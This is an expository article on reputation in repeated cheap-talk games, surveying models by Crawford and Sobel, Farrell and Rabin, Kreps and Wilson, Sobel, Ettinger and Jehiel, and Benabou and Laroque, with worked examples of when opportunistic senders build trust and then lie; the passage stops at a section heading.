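# Reputation for truthful announcements in repeated cheap-talk games

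## Costless announcements, types of sender and what a record can show

In a repeated cheap-talk game, two parties deal with each other over many periods. In each period, the sender makes an announcement and the receiver decides what to do after hearing it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe such announcements as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Making one does not in itself lower the sender's payoff or limit what the sender can do, and the receiver cannot check it at the time. Such announcements are common in job interviews, sales pitches and threats between rivals. Since the early 1980s, game theorists have asked when a receiver has reason to believe them and what difference the sender's record makes. A sender's record is whatever receivers know about whether its past announcements turned out to be true.

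### A single announcement

A costless announcement can still be informative. In an example from Farrell and Rabin, a company called Rayco wants to put Sally in a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low, but only Sally knows her ability. Suppose she would be bored in the undemanding job if her ability is high and miserable in the demanding job if it is low. A mistake by Rayco would then hurt her too, so she has no reason to lie, and Rayco believes what she says. Now suppose the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She will say "high" in either case, and Rayco will learn nothing.

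Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed the case between these extremes, where the sender wants the receiver to believe something slightly different from the truth. In equilibrium, when neither party would gain by changing its own plan alone, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth. Under fairly general conditions, the receiver does better the closer the two parties' preferences are. The vagueness keeps the sender honest because, with only a few broad ranges to choose from, the smallest available exaggeration may be bigger than the sender wants.

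When interests are directly opposed, nothing survives. Crawford (2001), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, uses a game modelled on the Allied choice of landing place in 1944. The sender attacks at Calais or Normandy, the receiver defends one of the two, and whatever one side gains the other loses. An undefended Calais is the bigger prize. With a value of 2 for that prize, the payoffs (sender's first) are:

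| | Receiver defends Normandy | Receiver defends Calais |
|---|---|---|
| Sender attacks Calais | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Sender attacks Normandy | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |

Without talk, each side has to be unpredictable. The sender attacks Calais one time in three, the receiver defends Normandy one time in three, and the sender earns 2/3 on average. Now suppose the sender announces its target beforehand. If an announcement led the receiver to defend Calais more than two times in three, the sender would make it and land in Normandy, earning more than 2/3 on average. If an announcement led the receiver to defend Normandy more than one time in three, the sender would make it and land at Calais, again earning more than 2/3. Any announcement that changes the receiver's defense therefore leaves the receiver worse off. The receiver does best to ignore them all, so the sender has no reason to prefer one announcement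 to another, a situation game theorists call babbling.

Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, even when the players' interests align, because a sender whom nobody listens to does equally well whatever she says. Farrell and Rabin think it absurd to predict babbling where Sally has no motive to lie. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. In the landing game, the speaker has a motive to mislead, so babbling is the only equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin add that real people seem to lie less, and to question one another less, than the theory implies.

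### A future to lose and a type to infer

Repetition changes this in two ways, and economists call both "reputation". Mailath and Samuelson (2013) draw the important distinction between them in *Reputations in Repeated Games*.

The simpler effect is that the sender now has future payoffs to lose. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, illustrates this with a firm that chooses high or low effort while each customer chooses an expensive or a cheap product. The firm earns 2 per period if it chooses high effort and customers buy the expensive product. With low effort, it earns 3 if they buy the expensive product and 1 if they buy the cheap one. To compare payoffs at different dates, the firm weights each future period's money using a discount factor between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today, and a dollar two periods from now is worth 81 cents. A patient firm has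 a discount factor close to 1.

Suppose customers trust the firm until it first slacks, and never again after that. Slacking then gains the firm 1 today and loses it 1 in every later period. With a discount factor d, those losses are worth d/(1 − d) today, which is at least 1 whenever d is at least one half. So a moderately patient firm keeps working hard. But the same game has another equilibrium in which customers never trust the firm and the firm always slacks.

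In this account, trust is a convention backed by punishment. Customers already know exactly what the firm wants, so they learn nothing from its good conduct. Mailath and Samuelson point out that, under the theory, customers have no reason to think hard work is more likely now than at the start, however many times the firm has worked hard.

A record counts as evidence only if the receiver is unsure what type of sender it faces. A sender's type is whatever the sender knows about itself and the receiver does not, such as its preferences or a rule it follows. The two most important types here are the honest sender, which always tells the truth or always does what it announced, and the opportunistic sender, which tells the truth only when it benefits from doing so. Suspicion is the probability the receiver assigns to the sender being opportunistic, and doubt is the probability it assigns to the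 present announcement being false.

Bayes' rule, which is used to revise probabilities, weights each type by how likely that type was to produce what the receiver saw. Suppose suspicion starts at 20 percent, and the receiver thinks an opportunistic sender would tell the truth half the time in periods like this one. The probability that the sender is honest and tells the truth is 0.8, and the probability that the sender is opportunistic and tells the truth is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. After one true announcement, suspicion falls to 0.1/0.9, or about 11 percent, and after a second it falls to about 6 percent. A single false announcement would raise it to 100 percent, provided honest senders never make mistakes.

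That calculation assumes that an opportunistic sender would have lied half the time. If the periods so far were trivial, a lie might have gained the sender so little that even an opportunist was sure to tell the truth. Both types would then behave alike, and suspicion would stay at 20 percent however many true announcements the sender made. The receiver would have been right to have no doubt about any of those announcements. But if an opportunist would certainly lie in the next period, doubt would jump to the full 20 percent, because the earlier truthful announcements did not lower suspicion.

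### What the announcement is about

An announcement enters the record only when somebody finds out whether it was true, and that depends on its subject.

Some announcements concern a fact in the world, like Sally's ability, so the claim is already true or false when she makes it. Rayco finds out whether it was true afterwards, by watching her work. Other employers find out only if her performance becomes public.

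Other announcements concern the sender's own next action. In Farrell and Rabin's example, Susan and Roberto want to have dinner together, and she tells him "I'm off to Eatery 2." If she goes elsewhere, he finds out that evening when she doesn't appear. Sometimes the receiver sees only a result that depends partly on luck. In Mailath's version of this problem, diners taste the meal but never observe the cook's effort, so a bad dinner is evidence of slacking but not proof.

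Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for talk about intentions. An announcement is self-signaling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the sender has an incentive to carry it out once the receiver believes it. Susan's remark passes both tests. A promise to work hard in a prisoner's dilemma, where each partner does better by shirking whatever the other does, fails both. A harder case is a stag hunt, which Farrell and Rabin take from Robert Aumann. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 8. Artemis's announcement "I plan to hunt stag" is self-committing, since she will want to hunt stag if she thinks Calliope will too. But it is not self-signaling, because even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she prefers that Calliope hunt stag,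 which gives Artemis 8 instead of 7. Aumann concluded that Calliope should disbelieve the announcement. Farrell and Rabin take his argument seriously but still expect talk to help. A record could also help Calliope, because if Artemis had broken such a promise to her before, Calliope would have seen it.

A third kind of announcement is the claim to be already bound. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a bargainer can gain by irreversibly giving up some of its freedom of choice, because an opponent who sees that it cannot retreat has to give way. In his example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and lets the seller see it. A commitment claim only states that one has made such a commitment, without showing evidence of it.

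Such a claim is much harder to expose than a false statement about Sally's ability. Unless the receiver can inspect the binding device, the lie is revealed only if the sender later does what it said it could not do. Schelling writes that such a concession may "mark a prior commitment as a fraud". But the sender has no occasion to concede if the receiver gives way, and if the receiver resists and the sender carries on as announced, an onlooker still cannot tell whether the sender had to or chose to. A sender could therefore make several false commitment claims without a lie appearing on its record.

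### Small uncertainties and a known end

Threats to act if challenged have the same gap, and the first formal models of reputation grew out of one such threat. In the chain-store game, which Reinhard Selten published in 1978, a shop with branches in many towns faces one potential competitor in each, one town after another. The shop wants them all to believe that it will start a price war if they enter. In each town, it loses 1 if it fights, gets 0 if it gives way, and gets more than 1 if the competitor stays out. A competitor gains from entering if the shop gives way and loses if the shop fights.

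Selten showed that the shop cannot deter later competitors by fighting early ones, although this looks like the obvious strategy. In the last town there are no later competitors to deter, so the shop gives way, and the competitor, foreseeing this, enters. A fight in the next-to-last town therefore cannot influence what happens in the last, so the shop gives way there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, pointed out the strange implication that even if the shop had somehow fought every entrant so far, the next one would still confidently expect it to give way.

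Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, changed one assumption by having competitors give some small probability to the shop being "strong", a type that benefits from fighting. If an ordinary shop gives way once, it proves itself ordinary, everyone enters from then on, and it earns nothing more. With many towns left, it will fight at a loss to avoid this, and competitors who understand this stay out. If a competitor would gain as much from entering unopposed as it would lose in a fight, it stays out with n towns to go when the probability of a strong shop exceeds (1/2)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of a strong shop and more than ten towns left, no competitor enters, and the shop would certainly fight one that did.

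Reputation deters competitors less near the end of the game. If the shop initially has a 10 percent chance of being strong, competitors stay out until three towns remain, and then one enters. An ordinary shop fights this entrant with probability one third. If the shop fights, the chance that it is strong rises to 25 percent by Bayes' rule, and the next competitor may stay out. If it gives way, competitors know that it is ordinary.

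Milgrom and Roberts reached much the same result with a different model. In it, every profit-seeking firm loses by fighting, but competitors think there is a tiny chance that this firm follows a fixed rule of always fighting or always sharing the market. That chance makes the firm's past conduct informative, and a reputation is worth more to the firm the more markets remain and the more patient it is. The four economists also wrote a joint paper that year on the prisoner's dilemma. According to Mailath, it showed that a small chance that the other player automatically answers cooperation with cooperation is enough to sustain cooperation through most of a long but finite game.

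These results depend on the kind of uncertainty the model assumes. Kreps and Wilson suspected that an analyst could get almost any outcome by choosing that uncertainty cleverly, and they admitted that game theory doesn't help with the choice. In Mailath's firm-and-customer game, a small chance that the firm always works hard greatly changes what a patient firm can earn, while a small chance that it always slacks has very little effect. Similarly, if a receiver is certain that no sender is honest, no record of announcements will change its mind.

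A shop that builds a reputation for fighting price wars loses money in each one, whereas a sender of cheap talk gives up only what its lies would have earned, which may be little. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled how a sender becomes credible by passing up lies and when it does best to tell a profitable one, which receivers believe because its record is clean.

Timing also matters because the stake, meaning how much one period's decision matters compared with the others, can vary a great deal. In Selten's game the towns all count equally, so the temptation to give up a reputation comes as the end approaches. If a single period in Mailath's game mattered ten times as much as the rest, slacking in that period would gain the firm 10 while its future losses stayed the same, and the discount factor needed to keep it working hard would rise from one half to about 0.91. A period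 with a stake far above the others is a decisive moment. It can come long before the end of a relationship, and an opportunistic sender may have been telling the truth all along in preparation for it. The receiver has the most to lose in that period and has to decide how much to rely on a clean record.

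## Sobel's model of earning belief and cashing it in

In Sobel's model, a receiver has to rely on a sender whose motives it doesn't know. According to *Honestly Dishonest*, a later paper on repeated talk, the two interact a fixed number of times. The sender is either a "friend", whose preferences match the receiver's, or an "enemy", whose preferences are the reverse. The friend is an honest sender, and the enemy, or "opposed sender", is the most hostile kind of opportunistic sender.

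Morris (1997), who extended Sobel's framework, describes each period as follows. The state of the world is either 0 or 1, independent of earlier states, and some periods matter more than others. The sender makes a costless announcement about the state, which Sobel's sender knows exactly and Morris's knows only through a noisy signal. The receiver then chooses an action from a continuous range, and chooses a higher one the more likely it thinks state 1 is. Everyone then sees the true state, so the receiver knows whether the announcement was true before hearing the next one.

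If there were only one period, an opposed sender would want to mislead the receiver, as the Allies wanted to mislead Germany about whether they would land at Calais or Normandy. A receiver sure of the sender's hostility would ignore it. When more periods follow, telling the truth makes the sender look a little more like a friend. Morris describes the bad adviser as sometimes telling the truth to invest in its reputation and sometimes lying to exploit it. For the receiver, Salonen and Wiberg (1987) wrote in *Reputation Pays*, this means that such partnerships last until someone cashes in on their reputation.

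Ettinger and Jehiel (2020), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, borrow an everyday case from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. When the first guest in a large party chose a starter, a waiter named Vincent would say that it wasn't the best that evening and suggest a cheaper one. This won the table's trust, so he could then recommend the most expensive wine. The cheaper starter reduced the bill a little, but the wine added more than he had lost.

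Vincent gained nothing from being thought honest once the meal was over. Ettinger and Jehiel point out that this separates an opposed sender from the shop that fights price wars. An ordinary shop would happily be mistaken for a strong one forever. An opposed sender that was always trusted and never lied would only help the receiver, so it gains from a good reputation only by telling a lie that ends it.

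### One early truth and one later prize

A two-period game is enough to work out when an opposed sender should tell the truth first so that a later lie is believed. The state is 0 or 1, each with probability one half. After hearing the announcement, the receiver names a number between 0 and 1. The receiver's payoff is 1 minus the squared distance between that number and the true state, and the opposed sender's payoff is the squared distance.

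Under this rule, the receiver does best to name the probability it gives to state 1. If it hears "1" and its doubt is 20 percent, it names 0.8. The opposed sender then earns 0.2² = 0.04 if the announcement was true and 0.8² = 0.64 if it was false. More generally, the sender earns doubt² by telling the truth and (1 − doubt)² by lying, so it gives up 1 − 2 × doubt when it tells the truth. This loss is 1 for a fully trusted sender. It is zero at a doubt of one half, because the receiver names 1/2 whatever it hears and the sender earns 1/4 either way.

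Suppose that half of all senders are honest, and that the first period has a stake of 1 and the second a stake of V. An opposed sender that lies in the first period reveals that it is opposed, so the receiver ignores its second announcement and the sender earns V/4 in that period. If it tells the truth in the first period, it will lie in the second, since there is no later period in which being believed would benefit it.

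In equilibrium, opposed senders can't all lie immediately. If they did, a single true announcement would prove a sender honest, so an opposed sender could tell the truth once and the receiver would trust it completely in the period worth V.

Opposed senders also cannot all wait. If they did, the first announcement would always be true, receivers would believe it completely, and a lie there would earn the full 1. Suspicion in the second period would still be one half, so a lie then would earn only V/4, the same as a sender already known to be opposed gets. A sender who waited would therefore give up 1 and gain nothing, however large V was.

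So some opposed senders lie at once and others wait, in whatever proportion makes the two plans equally profitable. Call the share that lies at once p. (It can equally be the probability with which each opposed sender lies at once.) Doubt in the first period is p/2, so the truth costs 1 − p. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a sender is honest after one true announcement is 1/(2 − p). The two plans pay the same when

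1 − p = V × [1/(2 − p)² − 1/4].

The left side is what the sender gives up by telling the truth in the first period, and the right side is what a clean record adds in the second. As p rises, the left side falls and the right side rises, so each V has only one solution:

| Stake of the second period | Opposed senders that lie at once | Doubt about the first announcement | Suspicion after one true announcement |
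|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 34% | 24% |
| 5 | 37% | 18% | 39% |
| 20 | 15% | 8% | 46% |

A true first announcement reduces the receiver's suspicion that the sender is opposed, but the reduction is smaller when the later prize is bigger. With equal stakes, suspicion falls from 50 percent to 24. With a later prize of 20, it falls only to 46, because most opposed senders would also have told the truth. First announcements are most reliable in this second case, with only 8 percent false. A receiver that expected the same reliability in the second period would greatly underestimate how often it would be lied to.

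If a large majority of senders are honest, every opposed sender may do better by waiting. Suppose 80 percent are honest and V is 5. An opposed sender that waits earns nothing in the first period and 5 × 0.8² = 3.2 in the second, while one that lies at once earns 1 + 5/4 = 2.25. All of them therefore wait, as they would for any V above about 2.56. The receiver learns nothing from the first period and still puts the chance that the sender is opposed at 20 percent when the second begins.

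### Four ordinary periods before the key one

Ettinger and Jehiel use the same scoring rule in a game of twenty periods. The fifth, their key period, has a weight of 5, and every other period has a weight of 1. One sender in five is honest. Ettinger and Jehiel built the game for the laboratory, but they also solved it for fully rational players, who play rather differently from the people in the laboratory. They proved that the game has only one sequential equilibrium. In a sequential equilibrium, each player's plan is the best available at every point given that player's beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the plans by Bayes' rule.

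After an opposed sender's first lie, the receiver knows that the sender is opposed. In each later period, the sender lies half the time, the receiver chooses 1/2, and the sender's payoff is a quarter of that period's weight. The only open question is when the sender first lies.

Every opposed sender that has not yet lied does so in period 5. Telling the truth then would convince the receiver that the sender was honest, so a lie in period 6 would earn 1 instead of 1/4, a gain of 0.75. But doubt in period 5 is about 35 percent, so the sender would give up 5 × (1 − 0.7), or about 1.5, by telling the truth. Rational players would therefore play the first five periods the same way if the last fifteen were removed.

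This puts a constraint on the doubts. In any period, a sender with a clean record keeps it with a probability of 1 minus the receiver's doubt. Multiplying these probabilities over periods 1 to 5 gives the chance that a randomly chosen sender finishes period 5 without having lied. Only honest senders do, so the product must equal the honest share:

(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)(1 − q₄)(1 − q₅) = 0.2,

where q₁ is doubt in period 1, and so on.

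The other four conditions come from indifference. Just as in the two-period game, the price of telling the truth in one period must equal what a clean record adds in the next. Between ordinary periods this means that 1 − 2q₁ = (1 − q₂)² − 1/4, and likewise for q₂ and q₃ and for q₃ and q₄. The step into the key period is

1 − 2q₄ = 5 × [(1 − q₅)² − 1/4].

One way to solve the five equations is to guess the doubt in period 5 and work backwards. A guess of 0.40 gives about 0.23 in period 4, then 0.32, 0.40 and 0.44 in period 1. The product is then about 0.105, which would suit a population with roughly one honest sender in ten. Lowering the guess to about 0.354 brings the product to 0.2. Ettinger and Jehiel's solution, with suspicion and the timing of first lies worked out from it, looks like this:

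| Period | Suspicion before the announcement | Chance that a clean opposed sender lies | Doubt about the announcement | Share of opposed senders whose first lie comes here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 48% | 39% | 48% |
| 2 | 67% | 46% | 31% | 24% |
| 3 | 53% | 39% | 20% | 11% |
| 4 | 41% | 20% | 8% | 3% |
| 5 (key) | 35% | 100% | 35% | 14% |

Of every 100 senders, 20 are honest and 80 are opposed. Nearly half of the opposed senders lie immediately, and about 11 reach period 5 with a clean record. The receiver then faces about 31 senders with clean records, of whom about 11 are about to lie.

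Suspicion falls throughout, while doubt falls from 39 percent to 8 and then more than quadruples in a single step. The receiver cannot foresee this jump from the record alone. Foreseeing it requires knowing that period 5 is the key period and working out what an opposed sender would do then.

*An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel 2016), an earlier manuscript of the study, gives slightly different chances of a first lie: 0.477, 0.447, 0.368, 0.177 and 1. These imply that about 15 percent of opposed senders cash in at period 5, but they fail the indifference condition for the last step. Telling the truth in period 4 would lower an opposed sender's payoff by about 0.85 and add only about 0.70 in period 5, so it would rather lie in period 4. The published numbers satisfy the condition, so 14 percent is the figure to use.

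An opposed sender earns about 2.38 over the first five periods, whether it lies at once or waits for the key period. It would earn 2.25 if receivers ignored every announcement, so the chance to build a reputation raises its earnings by only about 6 percent when receivers understand the game. The sender gains a lot from cashing in only if receivers trust a clean record more than they should.

The receiver also gains from the four ordinary periods. If it first met a sender in the key period, with suspicion at 80 percent, the announcement would be useless, because opposed senders would lie just often enough to bring doubt to one half. After four true announcements, doubt is 35 percent, so the fifth is worth listening to, with caution.

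### Why clean liars never outnumber honest senders

In the 2016 manuscript, Ettinger and Jehiel explain why only a limited number of opposed senders can cash in. Suppose that, among senders with a clean record, those about to lie in the key period outnumbered the honest ones. The receiver would put the chance of a lie above one half and lean towards the opposite of whatever it heard. An opposed sender would then earn less by lying than by telling the truth, so the would-be liars would tell the truth, which contradicts the assumption that they were about to lie.

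So if 20 of every 100 senders are honest, at most 20 of the 80 opposed senders, or 25 percent, can be clean liars. The manuscript also covers the case in which all 80 try it. Receivers would trust the first four announcements completely, and doubt in period 5 would be 80 percent. An opposed sender would earn nothing for four periods and then 5 × 0.2² = 0.2 in the fifth. If it lied in period 1 instead, it would earn 1 immediately and 2 more over the next four periods.

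Ettinger and Jehiel also solved the game with a heavier key period and with fewer honest senders:

| Weight of the key period | Honest share | Opposed senders that stay clean and lie in the key period | Ceiling on that share | Suspicion in the key period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/5 | 14% | 25% | 35% |
| 10 | 1/5 | 18% | 25% | 42% |
| 5 | 1/10 | 7.5% | 11% | 40% |

Doubling the weight makes waiting to lie more attractive. More opposed senders wait, which makes the receiver more doubtful, until the added doubt cancels the advantage of waiting. Halving the share of honest senders makes opposed senders lie earlier, because a clean record earns less trust. They lie almost half the time in each of the first three periods, about as often as they would if the receiver ignored their messages.

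The ceiling also determines what happens when the key period matters far more than the periods before it. An opposed sender never loses more than 1 by telling the truth in period 4. If the key period has a weight of 1,000 and a clean record adds more than one thousandth of that weight, waiting is strictly better and every opposed sender waits. Unless they all wait, doubt must therefore be very close to one half. If honest senders are in the majority, every opposed sender does wait, and doubt equals the receiver's initial suspicion.

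In both cases the receiver ends up about as doubtful as it would have been with no record at all. If it had first met the sender at the decisive moment, its doubt would also have been one half in a mostly opposed population, and would have equaled its original suspicion in a mostly honest one. In this model, a record of small truths is good evidence about further small matters, but weaker evidence the larger the next matter is. When the stake is enormous, the receiver has to rely on its estimate of how common honest senders are.

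### Useful services and growing loans

In Sobel's theory, people can earn trust by performing useful services as well as through announcements. He offers the theory as a reason long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts. In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) list Sobel's loan model among those that produce "gradualism", where the parties begin with small stakes and raise them over time.

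Starting small limits the loss if the other party turns out to be dishonest, but it may not reveal whether they are. A borrower who defaults as soon as it is profitable will gladly repay $100 to receive $1,000, so the lender learns nothing from the repayment about what will happen to the $1,000. If the next loan were also $100, and no more loans followed, the same borrower would have no reason to repay the first. The lender learns something from repayment only if the present loan is large enough, compared with what comes next, that a dishonest borrower might have kept it.

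Salonen and Wiberg's example of a service shows that a board can learn nothing from a good record for a long time. The board fills the same post five times, choosing between a safe candidate and a more capable rival. The safe candidate is always worth 0.5 to the board. The rival is worth 1 if he follows the board's policy and 0 if he follows his own. The board thinks there is a one in three chance that he shares its aims. If he doesn't, he gets 2 from holding the post and following the board's policy, 3 from holding it and following his own, and 1 from following his own without the post.

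For a single term, the board would choose the safe candidate. Salonen and Wiberg describe an equilibrium over five terms in which it appoints the capable candidate for at least the first four. A capable candidate who secretly disagrees with the board still follows its policy with certainty in the first three terms, then with probability one half in the fourth and never in the fifth.

The board's suspicion therefore starts at 67 percent and stays there through three perfect terms. Only the fourth term is a test, and passing it lowers suspicion to 50 percent, where the board no longer cares whom it appoints. This candidate waits longer than Sobel's enemy because he values the post more than he dislikes behaving well. Salonen and Wiberg draw the political moral that an attractive enough job can keep a revolutionary quiet for a very long time without changing his views.

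In these examples the stakes are given. Atakan and colleagues let one of the parties set them, in a model where the adviser is unsure of the receiver's preferences. The adviser knows the state and wants the decision to match it. The receiver may share that aim, or may have a bias that makes it prefer a decision higher by an amount b. A biased receiver can imitate an unbiased one, which lowers its payoff by b² times the present stake. If it follows its own preference instead, the adviser stops informing it, which lowers its payoff by a quarter of the next stake when only one period remains. The biased receiver is indifferent between the two options when the next stake is 4b² times the present one, and the same ratio holds between every pair of consecutive periods in the longer game.

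When b is above 1/2, the stakes grow over time. With b equal to 1, each stake is four times the one before, and over ten periods the last decision carries three quarters of the total. Atakan and colleagues work through this case with an initial suspicion of 90 percent. For the first six periods a biased receiver behaves perfectly, and suspicion stays at 90 percent. It then falls, reaching 50 percent when the parties come to the last decision.

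So even under the best schedule of rising stakes, the adviser faces even odds at the end. The schedule does let the adviser speak truthfully throughout, which both parties prefer to silence. But it works by keeping a biased receiver on the verge of revealing its bias, and it isn't designed to establish the receiver's type before the large decision.

### What the result depends on

Sobel's model assumes that the honest sender tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, asked whether a well-meaning adviser who cares about being believed later would do so. His working paper gives the example of a social scientist who is not racist but whose honest advice on one question matches what racists recommend. Giving that advice would help the policymaker now, but it would make the social scientist look racist, so her later advice would carry less weight. She may therefore lie now so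 that her later advice can still help the policymaker.

An adviser's record is harder to interpret when good advisers choose their announcements to protect their reputations, especially in periods when little is at stake. Morris found that if the bad adviser always pushes in one direction, an equilibrium with a truthful good adviser exists when the current decision is important enough. When the decision is unimportant enough, announcements convey no information, so the receiver can't accumulate evidence from small truths.

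The objection is weaker against Sobel's own case. His enemy wants the receiver to be wrong whichever state is true, so it favours neither announcement, and neither "0" nor "1" looks suspicious in itself. Morris found that when the bad adviser is informed and has conflicting preferences but no particular leaning, concern for reputation gives the good adviser a reason to tell the truth. The assumption is therefore reasonable where the sender's possible hostility is general, and less reasonable where the receiver already suspects a particular agenda.

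The model also assumes that both sides know when the decisive period has arrived. Suppose a receiver in the twenty-period game failed to notice that period 5 was special and carried over its 8 percent doubt from period 4. An opposed sender's lie would then earn about 4.2 instead of 2.1. The equilibrium figures leave out this advantage for a sender that knows better than the receiver which period matters. The receiver also needs a fair idea of how many senders are honest and what the others want, since the calculation starts from both.

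The model also assumes that a sender's type is fixed and concerns only its motives, but a receiver may be unsure of the sender's ability too. *The Confidence Game* (2026), which models people delegating tasks to AI systems, gives the sender two hidden traits, honesty and ability. The sender earns a reward for being given the task, so it has to weigh immediate reward against future reputation. In such a setting, a true announcement may be evidence of honesty, ability, or both, so the receiver can't credit it entirely to honesty.

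The receiver's disbelief after a lie is more credible in Sobel's model than in many repeated games. When everyone already knows the sender's preferences, the receiver can threaten never to believe the sender again after one lie, but the two can then talk, and both may prefer to start afresh. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) shows that ruling out threats open to such renegotiation keeps the receiver's payoff below the best it could otherwise get from repeated play. Sobel's receiver, by contrast, ignores an exposed enemy because it has learned that their interests are opposed, which an apology can't change.

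That depends on a lie being conclusive evidence of the sender's type, which is true only because the sender in this model always knows the truth and the receiver always finds it out. In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque (1992) gave the sender imperfect information, so a false announcement might be an honest mistake. An opportunist could then deceive people repeatedly, and they would never be certain of it.

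## Records that contain honest mistakes

A financial journalist who recommends a share just before it falls may have lied or made an honest mistake. Benabou and Laroque modelled how far company insiders and market gurus can mislead the public when it can't tell the difference.

Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, describe the model in terms of such a journalist. In each period she receives a private signal about an asset, and the signal is sometimes wrong. An honest journalist always reports it. An opportunistic one trades on her own account, so she wants the public to believe the opposite of her signal. If she expects the price to rise, she wants other people to sell to her cheaply first. The public later sees what the asset was worth but never sees the signal, so it learns whether her report was right but cannot be sure whether she was honest.

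### What one miss costs

Suppose honest senders are right 90 percent of the time and opportunistic ones 60 percent. An opportunist with equally good information gets down to 60 percent by reversing her report three times in eight. (One in ten of those lies comes true by accident and improves her record.)

Suppose an honest sender makes a false announcement 10 percent of the time, by mistake, and an opportunistic sender makes one 40 percent of the time. If the receiver starts out believing there is a 20 percent chance that the sender is opportunistic, the probability that the sender is opportunistic and makes a false announcement is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The probability that the sender is honest and makes one is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. These are equal, so after one false announcement the chance that the sender is opportunistic rises to 50 percent. A false announcement multiplies the odds that the sender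 is opportunistic by four (0.4/0.1), and a true one multiplies them by two thirds (0.6/0.9).

| Record | Suspicion | Doubt about the next announcement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 16% |
| One miss | 50% | 25% |
| One miss, one hit | 40% | 22% |
| One miss, two hits | 31% | 19% |
| One miss, three hits | 23% | 17% |

Three correct tips almost repair the damage that one miss does to a sender's reputation. A miss also makes the receiver doubt the next tip much less than it makes the receiver suspect that the sender is an opportunist, because honest senders are sometimes wrong and opportunists are usually right. A receiver who only wants to know whether to act on the next ordinary tip therefore has little reason to drop the sender after one miss.

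How much a miss hurts a sender's reputation depends heavily on how often receivers expect honest senders to be wrong. If honest senders were right 99 percent of the time, a miss would raise the suspicion that the sender is an opportunist from 20 percent to 91 percent. If they were right only 70 percent of the time, the same miss would raise it to 25 percent. An opportunist therefore does best in a field where everybody knows that forecasts fail, and has a motive to exaggerate how hard her subject is. Pleading "I was misinformed" is also cheap talk. Honest senders and opportunists would both say it, so by itself it doesn't reduce the suspicion that the miss created. Real liars seem to care whether a lie can pass as a mistake. *The Way People Lie in Markets* reports an experiment in which reputation reduced the lies that investors could detect but had no effect on deniable ones.

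How much a miss damages a sender's reputation also depends on the record so far. If receivers' suspicion is 1 percent, a miss raises it only to about 4 percent. When a sender has an outstanding record, an honest mistake is the most likely explanation for almost any single miss, so the senders whom receivers trust most can most easily lie once and be excused.

### Deceiving the same people again

An opportunist who kept lying three times in eight would soon lose her credibility, so she has to lie less often to keep deceiving people. In a typical run of twenty announcements, she would have twelve hits and eight misses, which would raise suspicion from 20 percent to 99 percent. An honest sender would typically have eighteen hits and two misses, which would lower it from 20 percent to below 1 percent.

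Errors change an opposed sender's incentives in the two-period game from the previous section, where 80 percent of senders are honest and the second period matters five times as much as the first. With perfect information, every opposed sender told the truth in the first period, because a lie would have exposed them. Now suppose every sender's signal is wrong one time in ten. If all opposed senders told the truth in the first period, they would be wrong as often as honest senders, so a false announcement would leave the receiver's suspicion that the sender is opposed at 20 percent. Lying would then do them no harm in the second period, so they would all lie.

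In equilibrium, about 13 percent of opposed senders lie in the first period. The receiver initially believes there is a 20 percent chance that the sender is opposed. A false first announcement raises that to 34 percent, and a true one lowers it to 18 percent. A sender whose first lie turned out false can therefore still deceive the same receiver in the second period. Lying then earns it about 1.84, whereas a sender known to be opposed would get 1.25.

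*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) uses the same reasoning to show that such deception leaves evidence. In its model, other people observe a long-lived player's actions only through noisy signals. If they expected an opportunist to behave exactly like the honest type in some period, they would learn nothing from that period's signal, and the opportunist would have no reason to behave well then. So she must misbehave with some probability, and the signals continue to reveal a little about her type. Over an unlimited horizon, the others almost surely learn it.

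Benabou and Laroque's abstract says that opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out". An honest sender could produce any finite run of misses, so receivers can never be completely certain that a sender is dishonest. But Cripps and colleagues note that the sender in Benabou and Laroque's model also eventually reveals her type. Both statements are true, and which one matters depends on how many announcements a receiver will see. If the decisive moment comes after ten announcements, eventual revelation may come too late to help.

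Cripps and colleagues conclude that a reputation lasts only if there is a continuing source of uncertainty, such as a chance that the sender's type changes. Otherwise each small lapse does the sender almost no harm, but the lapses add up until everyone knows the sender's type.

In the example that Morris plots, a biased adviser lies most of the time when her reputation is very bad or very good, because one more report will hardly change it. When her reputation is middling, she lies less in order to improve it, as Benabou and Laroque's sender does. Mathevet and colleagues find something similar at very high reputations. In their model, a health agency knows the risk of infection exactly and wants the public to take precautions whether the risk is high or low. An opportunistic agency imitates a type that is only fairly honest and raises a false alarm in, say, 20 percent of low-risk periods,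 so one false alarm doesn't expose it. Once its reputation is very high, the opportunistic agency raises the alarm every time, and the public still complies. As anecdotal parallels, they mention Toyota's safety recalls and Volkswagen's diesel scandal, which came after both firms had reached peaks of popularity.

### An honest adviser with a reason to lie

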